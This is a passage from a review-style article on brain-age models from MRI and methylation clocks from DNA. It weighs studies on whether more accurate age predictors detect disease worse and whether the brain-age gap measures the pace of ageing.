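Ridge regression was the least accurate of the three at predicting age, but it had the largest effect sizes. Schulz and colleagues had chosen its penalty in the usual way, to maximise accuracy, so its larger effect sizes did not come from over-regularisation.

In *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, a companion study by the same group, Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet and a SWIN transformer on 27,538 UK Biobank scans. On healthy people, the MAE was 2.66 years for the ResNet and 2.67 for the transformer, and the two networks' brain age gaps separated patients from matched controls about equally well.

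The comparison can't establish that ridge regression succeeded because it is simple, since it also differed from both networks in accuracy and input data. Its measurements included total grey-matter volume, which may be especially informative about disease. The images given to the networks may have contained less of this information, because aligning brains to a template usually scales them toward a common size. Schulz and colleagues suggest that ready-made measurements may be an advantage for detecting broad changes. Training a network on the measurements, or a ridge regression on the images, would help to separate these explanations.

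Three further comparisons avoid the problem because each keeps the network type and input the same. Schulz and colleagues varied the number of training scans and the length of training, and compared six runs of each network that differed only in their random starting weights. They focused on depression, their largest clinical group. More training data and longer training both made the networks more accurate and reduced d. Among the six runs, those that predicted age better also tended to have a smaller d. This held for both types of network, and most of the other conditions showed similar patterns.

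The result from random starts matters in practice because developers often train several copies of a network, changing only the random start, and keep the one with the lowest MAE. On this evidence, they would be discarding the better detectors of depression. But with only six runs, one or two unusual ones could produce such a trend.

### Turning up the penalty

The clearest test of over-regularisation used ridge regression alone. Schulz and colleagues trained a series of models that differed only in the strength of the penalty, which they call α (the λ in the formula for regularisation), and increased it well past the value that gives the best age predictions. They reduced the training set to 5,000 people so that the effects of both too little and too much penalty would show, and repeated the series on ten random samples of that size.

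Age predictions were most accurate with α near 1,000. For most conditions, patients and controls were furthest apart with α near 100,000. In a range between the two optima, the MAE got worse and d got larger for every condition as the penalty grew. The penalty strength at which d peaked differed between conditions.

Another developer could not copy these values without adjusting them for the size of the training set. The penalty is weighed against squared errors summed over everyone in that set, so an α of 100,000 amounts to 20 per person with 5,000 people but only 3.6 with the full 27,538. Keeping the same balance with the full set would take an α of about 550,000.

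The loss in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. If Schulz and colleagues computed the MAE from raw predictions, as is usual, part of the increase comes from predictions shrinking toward the mean age, which age-bias correction removes, and only the rest is a real loss of information about age.

They chose the best penalty for each condition using the same patients and controls on whom they measured the gain. The highest d across penalties can never be lower than the d of the most accurate model, so a gain measured this way is never negative, and chance alone will usually make it positive. Choosing the penalty on half of the patients and measuring d on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

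Chance is a less convincing explanation for the direction of the result. If the penalty had no effect on detection, the best value for detection would be unlikely to lie far above the best value for age prediction in condition after condition. Still, the nine comparisons use the same models and probably share many controls, so they are not independent.

For the rarer diagnoses, the samples are too small to estimate effects precisely. Even with 95 Parkinson's patients and 95 controls, the 95% confidence interval for a small d extends about 0.28 in each direction, which is as large as the effect that Liang and colleagues found for depression. With 1,146 people in each group, as there may be for depression here, it extends about 0.08. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, because much of the chance variation affects both models alike. The error bars that Schulz and colleagues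 report show how much the results vary between models trained on different samples or from different starting weights. The patients stay the same, so the error bars don't include the uncertainty from sampling patients.

The results for fluid intelligence differed from those for the clinical conditions, and Schulz and colleagues do not settle on a reason. One possibility is that cognitive ability, unlike many disorders, is not linked mainly to features that are noisy predictors of age.

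### Which measurements the models relied on

Schulz and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from individual features, to find out what the penalty had changed. They compared the most accurate model with the one at α near 100,000, the penalty strength that worked best for five of the nine comparisons (alcohol dependency, depression, epilepsy, sleep disorders and stress).

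The top features of the most accurate model included local measurements, such as the volume of the pons, which is part of the brainstem, and the contrast between grey and white matter in the inferior parietal region, toward the back of the brain. The top features of the heavily penalised model included total grey-matter volume, grey-matter volume in the cortex and the average brightness of the third ventricle. Total grey matter rises and falls with hundreds of regional measurements, and a heavy penalty favours shared patterns like this because a model can represent them with many small weights. The accurate model also relied on a global feature, the total volume of fluid around the brain, so the two models don't divide perfectly into local and global.

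Schulz and colleagues think this explains the better detection. Many neurological and psychiatric disorders cause widespread changes, which a global measure can pick up even when the location of the damage varies between patients. The explanation is plausible, but SHAP values for age predictions cannot confirm it. They show which measurements affect the predicted age, but a measurement can strongly affect everyone's predicted age without contributing to the difference between patients and controls.

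The finding also fits poorly with Bashyam and colleagues' suspicion that very loose models fail because they rely on something simple, like the size of the ventricles. In UK Biobank, the models that detected disease better relied on simple, global measures. The choice of diseases may explain some of this difference. Alzheimer's disease damages certain regions, such as the hippocampus, earlier and more heavily than others, so detecting it may require more local detail than detecting alcohol dependency.

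If a good detector depends so heavily on total grey matter, a clinic may not need the predicted age. It could instead compare a patient's grey-matter volume with that of healthy people of the same age and sex. A fair test of the over-regularised model would compare it with this much simpler measure.

### Is a heavy penalty just another kind of underfitting?

Schulz and colleagues, in answer to Hahn's letter, say that it is not. In their view, a network whose training stops early has partly random features. These may pick up disease by coincidence, since even networks with entirely random weights sometimes produce useful summaries of an image. But a ridge regression is fully trained at every level of penalty. It still learns how the brain changes with age, though the penalty limits how it can combine the features. They also point out that detection changed systematically with the strength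 of the penalty, which would be surprising if the improvement came from random features.

This works for ridge regression, but it doesn't cover everything in their study. Comparing shorter with longer training of the same network tests undertraining, much like the 2020 test, and the less trained networks again separated people with depression from controls better. Random features might explain that result, or the networks might learn disease-sensitive features early and later give them less weight. Fully training networks with a range of penalty strengths could help distinguish these possibilities. Schulz and colleagues suggest such an experiment for future work but warn that it would take a great deal of computing power.

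They also dispute that the most accurate model is the best norm. Training for accuracy gives little weight to features that vary a lot among people of the same age. The resulting model is a precise standard for how old a brain looks, but it may barely reflect the features that disease changes.

This answers only part of the letter. Hahn's group was also concerned with how to interpret one person's gap, and a doctor can't tell from a larger d whether a particular patient's gap of +7 years comes from disease or from the model's uncertainty. Researchers could combine the two approaches by choosing the penalty that best separates patients from controls and then scaling each gap by its uncertainty.

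### Different diseases in the two studies

The 2020 and 2025 experiments reached similar conclusions, but depression is the only diagnosis that both groups studied. Bashyam and colleagues found significant differences between their copies for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, which were not among Schulz and colleagues' nine comparisons. The three copies from 2020 did not differ significantly for depression. Both groups took their depressed patients from UK Biobank, so some of the same people may appear in both studies.

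Schulz and colleagues call for replication with more diseases and more kinds of model. They add that the time between diagnosis and scan varied from person to person, which could affect the results for a progressive condition such as Parkinson's disease differently from those for a stable one. Dementia is the use of brain age that researchers have pursued longest, but these two studies' direct evidence on it comes from only three saved copies of one network.

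## Do other studies find the same trade-off?

Most other studies do not find this trade-off. Apart from the two experiments that deliberately made models less accurate, researchers have usually found that accuracy at predicting age is a poor guide to how well the brain-age gap detects disease. A few found that accuracy and detection improve together. The clearest support for a trade-off comes from clocks that predict age from DNA.

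Finding that more accurate models detect disease worse is different from finding that accuracy makes no difference. In the first case, a developer should give up some accuracy, but in the second, doing so gains nothing, and the developer has to measure detection separately. Researchers often treat the two findings as the same. Tetereva and Pat, for example, cite both as evidence of a mismatch between accuracy and usefulness.

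Studies often find that the most accurate model is not the best detector. This result is consistent with a trade-off, but also with no relationship between accuracy and detection. If the two were unrelated, the most accurate of six models would not be the best detector five times out of six.

### Ten studies that compared kinds of scan

*A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* (Jirsaraie, Gorelik and colleagues, 2023) pooled research on models that combine several kinds of scan. Besides structural MRI, these include functional MRI, which records brain activity, and diffusion MRI, which shows the condition of the white matter. The review found 20 studies that compared the accuracy of such models, with 117 models in total. Ten of these studies, covering 55 models, also measured how useful each model was, using 13 outcomes that ranged from Alzheimer's disease to cognition and physical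 health.

Jirsaraie and colleagues measured usefulness by the correlation between the gap and the outcome, ignoring its sign. They rescaled the MAEs within each study so that the most accurate model scored 1 and the least accurate 0. Across all ten studies, accuracy and usefulness were unrelated (β = −0.02, p = 0.73). In one study, of people aged 60 to 85, the less accurate models were more useful (β = −0.54, p = 0.04). But with ten separate tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will reach p < 0.05 by luck.

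The pooled result doesn't rule out a modest relationship in either direction. Because of the rescaling, a model half a year less accurate than the best in its study can get the same score of 0 as a model five years less accurate. Ignoring the sign means a model counts as useful even if it makes patients look younger than healthy people. Both choices could hide a real relationship, and Jirsaraie and colleagues describe their statistical power as limited.

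They found a firmer pattern when they compared models by their number of features. Models with more features predicted age better (β = 0.52, p < 0.001) but were no more useful on average (β = 0.02, p = 0.75). These models were better at detecting Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, but for almost all other outcomes they were equally useful or less useful.

For these other outcomes, models that used only functional MRI tended to do best, although they were among the worst at predicting age. Adding structural measurements made them less useful. Jirsaraie and colleagues suggest that training favours structural measurements because these follow age more reliably, whether or not they are relevant to the outcome. This resembles the two-feature model, where a stable feature displaces a sensitive one. However, the contrast between diseases rests on little data, since only one of the ten studies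 included Alzheimer's disease.

Seven of the other ten studies tested only their most accurate model for usefulness, so they could not have found out whether a less accurate one was more useful.

### Cognition in healthy adults

Tetereva and Pat studied this question in 504 adults without dementia or stroke. Chronological age alone explained about 32% of the variation in fluid cognition. Adding brain age raised this by at most 1.6 percentage points, and the increase was not statistically significant for 16 of the 26 models.

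Across all 26 models, the corrected gap's link with cognition did not depend on accuracy, although two of the models, taken alone, suggest a trade-off. The most accurate model had an MAE of under 65 months, or about 5.4 years, and added less than half a percentage point. A far worse age predictor, which used brain activity during a distraction task, added up to 1.35 points. The best result was only 1.6 points, so any trade-off would be very small.

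Tetereva and Pat also used the same scans to train models to predict fluid cognition directly. Their predictions explained up to about 11 percentage points of the variation in fluid cognition that age and brain age together had missed, and the addition was significant for 24 of the 26 sets of features. We should expect these models to do better than brain age, since they were tested on the same quantity they were trained to predict, though always on people left out of training. Even so, the scans contained information about cognition that training on age had left unused. Choosing a different age model could recover at most a percentage point or two of the missed variation.

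### Six public packages on the same patients

The most careful comparison in patients was preregistered, meaning that the researchers registered their analysis plan before they began. In *Prediction of brain age using structural magnetic resonance imaging*, Dörfel, Ozenne and colleagues (2026) ran six freely available packages on scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American study. The sample had 857 people with normal cognition, 1,070 with mild cognitive impairment and 403 with Alzheimer's disease.

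The table gives each package's Cohen's d between the Alzheimer's patients and the people with normal cognition. The MAEs are estimated from the mean and standard deviation of the healthy group's gaps, assuming the gaps follow a bell curve.

| Package | Mean gap, healthy group (years) | Estimated MAE (years) | Estimated MAE with mean gap removed (years) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyment | −3.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.71 |
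| mccqrnn | −6.9 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| DeepBrainNet | −4.3 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.78 |
| brainage | −11.2 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 0.95 |
| brainageR | −2.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.73 |
| ENIGMA | −11.7 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 0.71 |

The brainage package separated the groups best, despite a very poor MAE caused by underestimating healthy people's ages by 11 years. A constant error like this shifts patients and controls equally, so it doesn't affect d, but it would badly mislead a doctor who relied on one patient's gap.

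Removing the constant error gives a fairer accuracy ranking, but the more accurate packages still aren't consistently better at detection. The most accurate package, pyment, and the least accurate, ENIGMA, have the same d. Dörfel and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage for either accurate or loosely fitting models. But a moderate relationship could easily be missed with only six packages that differ in their training data, inputs and algorithms.

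The packages also performed similarly at predicting which people with normal cognition would develop mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease within four years, as 64 of them did. The AUC ranged from 0.67 for mccqrnn to 0.73 for brainage, with confidence intervals up to 0.2 wide. A model that used only age, sex and image quality did about as well.

The UK Biobank results showed the need for a comparison with a simpler measure, and Dörfel and colleagues included one, grey-matter volume as a share of the volume inside the skull. Its d was 1.01, slightly higher than that of any package. The Alzheimer's patients were on average 2.6 years older than the healthy group, and grey matter shrinks with age, so part of this effect may only reflect their age. But a clinic choosing among the six packages should first consider whether grey-matter volume would be enough.

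### Accurate on which scans?

Dular and Špiclin concluded, like Bashyam's group, that the most accurate models are not necessarily the best at separating patients from healthy people, but their data can be interpreted as supporting the opposite conclusion.

They trained five types of neural network on 2,012 healthy people from seven public datasets. They trained each type five times from different random starting weights and averaged the predictions. On 247 other people from the same datasets, a network called SFCN came fourth out of five for accuracy. But it generally produced the largest gaps in patients, and it was the only one with a significant gap in all six patient groups.

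Four of those groups came from UK Biobank, whose data none of the networks had been trained on. SFCN was the most accurate of the five networks on healthy people from UK Biobank. The last three columns of the table show the patients' mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the healthy group's errors, which is roughly equivalent to Cohen's d.

| Network | MAE, training datasets (years) | MAE, UK Biobank (years) | Diabetes | Multiple sclerosis | Parkinson's disease |
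|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFCN | 3.25 | 3.32 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 3D VGG | 2.96 | 3.35 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| ResNet | 2.91 | 3.55 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| RelationNet | 3.06 | 3.73 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 2D VGG | 3.72 | 4.31 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

(The UK Biobank MAEs are those that remain after subtracting each network's mean error.)

For diabetes, the largest of these three groups with 454 patients, networks that were more accurate on UK Biobank mostly separated patients better. Multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease showed no such pattern, but these groups had only 114 and 58 patients. SFCN was also only 0.03 years more accurate than 3D VGG. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for a positive relationship and does not support an inverse one.

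The networks differed little on the other two groups, which came from an Australian dataset. The mean gap ranged from 5.5 to 6.5 years for Alzheimer's disease and from 2.1 to 2.6 years for mild cognitive impairment.

A model's accuracy can therefore depend on the dataset used to test it. BrainageR lost accuracy at the Amsterdam memory clinic, and *Sex-Dependent Effects of Cardiometabolic Health and APOE4 on Brain Age* reports a smaller loss on another outside dataset, where brainageR's MAE was 4.90 years. In *Bias and Generalizability of Brain Age Prediction Models*, Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce (2026) tested four public models on 1,634 people from four independent datasets. Dörfel and colleagues also tested three of these models. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce argue that researchers still don't understand well how such models perform on outside data, and that this holds back clinical use.

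A model can lose accuracy on a new scanner in two ways. It may overestimate or underestimate everyone's age by the same amount. This leaves Cohen's d unchanged, and a clinic can correct it if it has scans of healthy people from the same machine. Or the scanner may add noise that differs from person to person, which widens the spread among both patients and healthy people and makes the disease harder to detect.

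Making a model less sensitive to this second kind of error should improve both age prediction and detection. In the two-feature model, halving the noise in both features leaves their relative weights unchanged, halves the MAE and doubles d. A study that ranks models by their accuracy on unfamiliar scanners is partly measuring this robustness, so it may find that more accurate models detect better, even if raising accuracy further within one cohort makes detection worse.

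### Features that help with both tasks

*Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest positive result. It compares networks trained on the same scans and ages but with different losses (the quantity that training minimises). The standard loss, L1, is the MAE itself.

Contrastive learning instead works on the list of numbers that the network uses internally to describe each scan. Training makes two people's lists more alike if they are close in age and less alike if they are far apart. The version that Barbano and colleagues favour pushes the lists apart more strongly the more the two people differ in age.

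When they trained on healthy people from all four of their datasets, the two losses gave nearly the same accuracy on healthy people in ADNI, with an MAE of 3.39 years for the contrastive loss and 3.45 for the standard one.

They then took networks that had learned to predict age from mostly young, healthy people, with an average age of 25, and trained them further to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. With the standard loss, networks that had predicted age better were hardly any better at the new task (r = 0.10). With the contrastive loss, accuracy on the two tasks was almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99). Barbano and colleagues argue that standard training uses all of a network's capacity on age, while contrastive training produces a richer description of the brain.

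A correlation of 0.99 is remarkable for any two measures of a neural network's performance, and other groups should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. The result also doesn't concern the brain-age gap. The further training used diagnoses, so the network could give new weight to any information about disease in its description. The gap is a single number from a model trained without diagnoses, and it leaves out anything that doesn't affect the predicted age.

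The contrastive loss described the brain better, but Barbano and colleagues found that it barely improved how well the gap itself identified Alzheimer's patients. In ADNI, the AUC was 0.82 with the contrastive loss and 0.81 with the standard one. In a second dataset, the AUCs were 0.73 and 0.72, respectively.

*A Cautionary Tale of Self-Supervised Learning for Imaging Biomarkers* (Reynolds, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) also found a positive relationship, with an exception that matters for benchmarking. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from scans without labels. One common method, SimCLR, trains it to match two altered copies of the same image.

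The researchers compared such features with 104 ready-made measurements of cortical thickness and regional volume from the program FreeSurfer. They also tested their own hybrid, R-NCE, which learns to reproduce the FreeSurfer measurements and then to capture whatever else distinguishes one scan from another.

They fitted a linear age model to each set of features, using 4,000 people from UK Biobank, and tested the models on another 26,815. The MAE was 4.05 years for R-NCE, 4.56 for FreeSurfer and 4.65 for SimCLR. To measure disease detection, they trained simple classifiers on the same features in 2,431 people from ADNI. The three sets of features ranked in the same order at telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. R-NCE was also better than FreeSurfer at predicting who would develop Alzheimer's disease within two or three years, but slightly worse at telling people with mild cognitive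 impairment from healthy people.

The exception is SimCLR and three other self-supervised methods, which did worse than FreeSurfer on every task in ADNI except predicting age. In UK Biobank, SimCLR's MAE was only about a month worse than FreeSurfer's. A developer who compared the two only on age prediction would have judged them practically equal and missed that FreeSurfer was clearly better at detecting disease.

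(The p-values for these comparisons, mostly below 0.0001, look more certain than they are. Reynolds and colleagues calculated them from 1,000 resamplings of the same people, so they understate how much the results could change with new patients.)

As in the contrastive study, these classifiers were trained on diagnoses. Reynolds and colleagues also compared the three gaps with findings from brains examined after death, and these associations did not follow the order of accuracy. All three gaps were associated with Alzheimer's damage. The gaps from the most and least accurate features were also associated with amyloid in the brain's blood vessels, but FreeSurfer's gap was not.

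### Clocks that predict age from DNA

The best evidence for an inverse relationship outside the two brain-scan experiments comes from methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that change with age. In *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019) investigated what happens to the link between a methylation clock and mortality as the clock's age predictions improve.

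They collected 13,661 samples, nearly all of them blood, from 14 cohorts. They built 65 training sets by drawing between one and 13 cohorts at random, and fitted two kinds of linear model to each. More training data made the clocks more accurate, and the best had a typical error (root-mean-square) of 2.04 years. The researchers estimated that methylation could in principle account for practically all the variation in people's ages.

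They then calculated gaps for two groups of older Scots, always using clocks that had not been trained on that group. One group had 436 people aged about 79, of whom 386 died during follow-up. The other had 906 people aged about 70, of whom 214 died. The association between the gap and death weakened as the training sets grew.

Each hazard ratio in the table is the factor by which the death rate rises with a larger gap. Other researchers built the first two clocks, which are older and less accurate. The other two are Zhang's, one for each kind of linear model, built from the largest training sets.

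| Clock | Hazard ratio, older group (95% CI) | Hazard ratio, younger group (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Hannum | 1.12 (1.02–1.23) | 1.18 (1.02–1.37) |
| Horvath | 1.09 (1.00–1.20) | 1.19 (1.06–1.32) |
| Elastic net | 1.08 (0.91–1.27) | 1.00 (0.79–1.28) |
| BLUP | 1.20 (0.99–1.46) | 1.25 (0.95–1.64) |

Zhang and colleagues' best clock was the elastic-net clock, and its gap had no detectable link with death. The results for their BLUP clock are less clear. Its two hazard ratios are at least as high as those of the older clocks, but neither is statistically significant, so the link with death may have weakened without disappearing.

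The older clocks had also picked up differences in the mix of white cells in people's blood, because each kind of cell has different methylation. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the mix, only one of the four associations for the Hannum and Horvath clocks was still significant. They also found that clocks from small training sets were more prone to this confounding. Some of the information lost as clocks became more accurate was therefore about blood cells, which was useful for predicting death but got in the way of understanding ageing within cells.

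Zhang's clock also predicted death poorly in later tests. *CheekAge, a next-generation epigenetic buccal clock, is predictive of mortality* reports a hazard ratio of 1.04 for Zhang's clock, indistinguishable from no effect, compared with 1.21 for a clock based on cheek cells. But that analysis used the same Scottish cohorts, so it adds little independent support.

*Epigenetic age acceleration and mortality risk prediction in US adults* (2025) is more informative. Zhang's clock had the highest correlation with chronological age of the clocks tested (0.90), yet it was not among the five whose gaps predicted death. GrimAge, which was trained on health measures as well as age, predicted death best by far, with a hazard ratio of 1.51.

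Among the other clocks, the relationship between age accuracy and predicting death is not simple. Hannum's clock correlated with age at 0.88, Horvath's at 0.82 and Vidal-Bralo at 0.66, and all three predicted death, with hazard ratios between 1.10 and 1.14. Weidner's clock had the lowest correlation, 0.60, and was not among the five. These results would fit clocks being most informative about health at some intermediate level of age accuracy. But SkinBlood, which also correlated with age at 0.88, was not among the five either, so two clocks that track age equally well can differ in how informative they are about health.

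### Why the answers differ

Bashyam's and Schulz's groups mostly compared versions of one model that differed in a single respect, and Zhang's group varied the training data in the same way. Most of the other researchers compared models that differed in nearly everything. In the two-feature model, some accuracy gains lower Cohen's d and others raise it. A mixed collection of models will contain both kinds, and they can cancel out. The average relationship between accuracy and Cohen's d can therefore be near zero even if there is a real trade-off within each model. In that case, accuracy is a poor guide for a hospital choosing among finished models, while a developer tuning one model may have to give up some accuracy.

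How close a model is to perfect accuracy probably matters too. The best methylation clock had a typical error of about two years. In Dörfel and colleagues' comparison, even pyment's gaps had a standard deviation of 3.8 years among healthy people. If usefulness peaks at some intermediate accuracy, methylation clocks may already be more accurate than that, while many brain-age models are still near or below it.

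The severity of the disease could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Jirsaraie and colleagues found that more features helped for two conditions, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, which both cause widespread brain shrinkage. Ageing does too, and the trade-off should be smallest for diseases that resemble it. Subtler conditions may affect features that a model trained on age doesn't use.

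But Bashyam's group found their clearest differences for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, where the trade-off should be smallest if this explanation is right. The reason may be undiagnosed disease in the training set, to which they attribute the tightly fitted copy's weakness. Repeating Schulz's penalty experiment on Alzheimer's patients, with and without amyloid-positive people in the reference cohort, would test both ideas.

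## Does the brain-age gap measure brain ageing at all?

In healthy adults, a gap computed from a single scan measures the rate of brain ageing poorly, if at all. The experiments described so far evaluated brain-age models by how well their gaps separated patients from healthy people. But many researchers also interpret the gap as a rate, and assume that someone with a gap of +7 years is ageing faster than their peers. A gap can separate patients from healthy people well without measuring the rate of ageing, because a brain can look old for reasons unrelated to how fast it is changing now.

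### Three women with the same gap

Three women of 60 could each have a gap of +7 years for different reasons. The first woman's brain has aged 35% faster than normal since she was 40. The second had a serious head injury at 45 but has otherwise aged at the normal rate. The third has had a thinner cortex than most people since birth, and her brain has looked seven years too old throughout her adult life.

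| | Gap at 40 | Gap at 50 | Gap at 60 | Gap at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster ageing | 0 | +3.5 | +7 | +10.5 |
| Injury at 45 | 0 | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Different from birth | +7 | +7 | +7 | +7 |

A scan at 60 can't distinguish the three women. A second scan at 70 would identify the first woman, but it still wouldn't distinguish the other two. Only the first is ageing unusually fast, so a drug meant to correct fast ageing would have nothing to correct in the others.

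*Individual variations in ‘brain age’ relate to early-life factors* (Vidal-Piñeiro et al., 2021) sets out these three explanations and tests the first and third.

### Do people with large gaps change faster?

A brain-age model was trained on single scans from 38,682 UK Biobank participants aged 45 to 83, using 365 structural measurements. It was then applied to another 1,372 participants who had two scans about 2.3 years apart. Its mean absolute error was 3.31 years, about the same as that of similar models.

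For each person, the researchers compared the average gap across the two scans with the yearly change in the gap. Using only the first scan's gap would bias the comparison, because a gap that is too high by chance tends to be lower the next time. They repeated the analysis with a second algorithm, and again in Lifebrain, a collection of mostly European studies, with 1,792 people for training and 1,500 for testing. Some Lifebrain participants had follow-up scans over as long as 11 years.

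If large gaps came from fast ageing, they should have kept growing, but they did not in any of the three analyses. In the main one, each extra year of gap was associated with the gap growing slightly more slowly, by 0.016 years per year (p = 0.04). The other two estimates, −0.003 and −0.007, were indistinguishable from zero.

A study can also miss a real link because it is too imprecise, so Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues calculated how large a positive link their data could exclude. In all three analyses, they could rule out the gap growing by more than an extra 0.010 years annually for each year of gap. The first woman in the example has a gap of 7 years that grows by 0.35 years annually, which is 0.05 years for each year of gap.

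If gaps at 60 combine lifelong differences with steady differences in pace that began at 40, the limit of 0.010 means that differences in pace could explain at most roughly a fifth of the variation in gaps. If the differences in pace began at birth, they could explain up to roughly 60%, so this test is weaker at ruling out a very slow divergence.

A separate check also found little divergence. If people age at different speeds, their gaps should differ more as they get older. In both datasets, the spread of the gaps grew by less than 0.4 years between the youngest and oldest participants.

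People with larger brain-age gaps had faster growth of the lateral ventricles and of dark spots in the white matter, but the gap did not predict a composite measure of change across the brain.

### Birth weight and genes

To test the third explanation, the researchers looked for links between the brain-age gap and factors fixed at birth. Among 770 people with birth weights between 2.5 and 4.5 kg, each extra kilogram was associated with a gap 0.70 years lower (p = 0.02). Birth weight had no detectable link with how the gap changed between scans.

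They also estimated each person's inherited tendency toward a high gap using a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. In 1,339 people, a higher score was associated with a higher gap (p < 0.001) but not with faster growth of the gap.

These links are small. Birth weight explained about 0.9% of the variation in gaps and the polygenic score about 2%. The genetic result is also partly circular, because the researchers built the score from other people's gaps, measured at a single scan. It shows that the gap is partly inherited, but not at what age the genes act.

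So the study gives much better evidence against the gap measuring the current pace of ageing than for it measuring conditions at birth. The gaps at the two scans correlated at 0.81, so they reflect something fairly stable. In people over 45, that could be an old injury as easily as a lifelong difference, and Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues did not investigate past injuries.

### What the reviewers objected to

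The journal eLife published its reviewers' comments on *Individual variations in ‘brain age’ relate to early-life factors* with the researchers' replies. One reviewer thought "early-life influences" was an overstatement, since the phrase suggests childhood experiences and the study measured only birth weight and genes. The researchers changed the term to "congenital factors" in much of the text, though the title still refers to early life. The same reviewer found almost no discussion of limitations, and they added a section on them.

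The other reviewer, Xi-Nian Zuo, asked what such weak associations could mean in so large a sample. He also wanted the paper to distinguish variation between people from variation within one person, which can't be separated with only one scan per person. The researchers answered that the gap is highly reliable, meaning repeated measurements give similar results, but has low validity as a measure of brain ageing because most of its variation comes from other things.

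They were less sure about the reliability of the yearly change, which nobody had established. The yearly change is the difference between two imperfect measurements, and a healthy brain changes little over two years. They argued that even with a mediocre reliability of about 0.4, more than 1,200 people would be enough to detect small effects.

This is a reasonable answer. Random error in the yearly change makes the estimated link less precise but doesn't push it toward zero, and the limit of 0.010 already allows for that imprecision. The result was also the same for the 424 Lifebrain participants with more than four years of follow-up. But the study excluded people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease from Lifebrain, and Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues accept that a patient's gap may reflect ongoing tissue loss more than a healthy person's does.

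### Later studies with repeated scans

Korbmacher, Vidal‐Pineiro and colleagues (2025), in *Cross‐Sectional Brain Age Assessments Are Limited in Predicting Future Brain Change*, repeated the test with 2,520 UK Biobank participants and added diffusion MRI. The gap explained less than 1% of the variation in their summary measures of later change. Only the gap from T1-weighted scans was positively associated with overall brain change, and the association was small (standardised coefficient 0.05). They conclude that the gap reflects the state of a brain and gives little information about its rate of change. The two studies share a data source and a researcher, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

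Dörfel and colleagues also included patients in their comparison of six public packages. They found that no package's gap predicted how much grey matter people with normal cognition or mild cognitive impairment would lose over four years. Among Alzheimer's patients, three of the six did, with absolute correlations between 0.21 and 0.27. All six gaps predicted memory decline in people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, but in people with normal cognition the links were weak at best.

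However, at least one study of healthy people, led by University College London, found that a higher brain age predicted more brain shrinkage over the following two years, according to MLO's *Poor heart health predicts premature brain aging* (2022).

Age may explain some of the disagreement. Grødem, Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues studied the volumes of six brain structures and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life*. If they are right, a gap of +7 years is more likely to reflect ageing in an 80-year-old than in a 50-year-old.

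### Why training on age hides differences in pace

The preprint *Reconsidering Brain Age* (2026) argues that the training target causes this failure. Training a model to predict chronological age favours features that change in much the same way in everyone. The model gives little weight to features that change quickly in some people and slowly in others, even though a measure of ageing rate has to capture those differences.

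The two-feature model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose both features have measurement noise with an SD of 3 years. The first feature changes at the same pace in everyone. The second has changed at different paces in different people since age 40, with an SD of 20%, so by age 60 the differences in pace have produced a spread with an SD of 4 years. At that age the variances of the two features are 9 and 9 + 16 = 25, so the best weights for predicting age are 0.74 and 0.26. Differences in pace account for 64% of the variance in the second feature but only 17% of the variance in the gap.

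With one scan per person, training cannot keep differences in how fast brains age while discarding differences that have been there all along. Both kinds make people of the same age differ and count as error in predicting age.

*Reconsidering Brain Age* predicts two kinds of mistake. A lifelong difference may look like accelerated ageing, and real degeneration may barely affect the gap. The preprint supports these predictions with theoretical analysis and simulations, then tests each one on real scans.

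For these tests, the researchers trained two models on data from 42,590 UK Biobank participants. One was an elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on its weights, and the other used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Both used the area, thickness and volume of cortical regions and the volumes of deeper structures.

The first test used birth weight, in UK Biobank and a Norwegian cohort. Birth weight doesn't change with age, so a link with the brain-age gap suggests that the gap reflects a stable difference between people rather than ageing. The models indicated faster ageing in people with low birth weight, but repeated scans gave no evidence of it.

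According to the supplement to *Reconsidering Brain Age*, this analysis adjusted for age, sex and scanning site but not for head size. Part of the link may therefore come from lighter babies growing into adults with smaller heads. That would still be a stable difference mistaken for ageing, but developers could adjust for it. Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues did adjust for head size and still found a link.

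The second test concerned tau, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers combined four North American studies that had measured tau with PET scans, and used a fixed threshold to classify people as tau-positive or tau-negative. They compared how strongly the gap and several simpler measurements were associated with being tau-positive. A single measurement of the hippocampus was more sensitive than the gap.

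This is weaker evidence about ageing rate than the birth-weight test, because having tau above a threshold is a state that participants reached at different times. The comparison also favours the hippocampus, which researchers chose knowing that Alzheimer's disease damages it early, whereas the brain-age models had no information about any disease. Still, the result agrees with Dörfel and colleagues' finding that plain grey-matter volume separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people at least as well as any brain-age package.

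The supplement describes both tests as a proof of concept, yet the preprint concludes that nobody should interpret the gap as a marker of brain ageing or brain health. The evidence from repeated scans mostly supports the claim about ageing. The claim about health goes too far, because a measure can be informative about health without measuring the pace of ageing.

### A stable difference can still forecast disease

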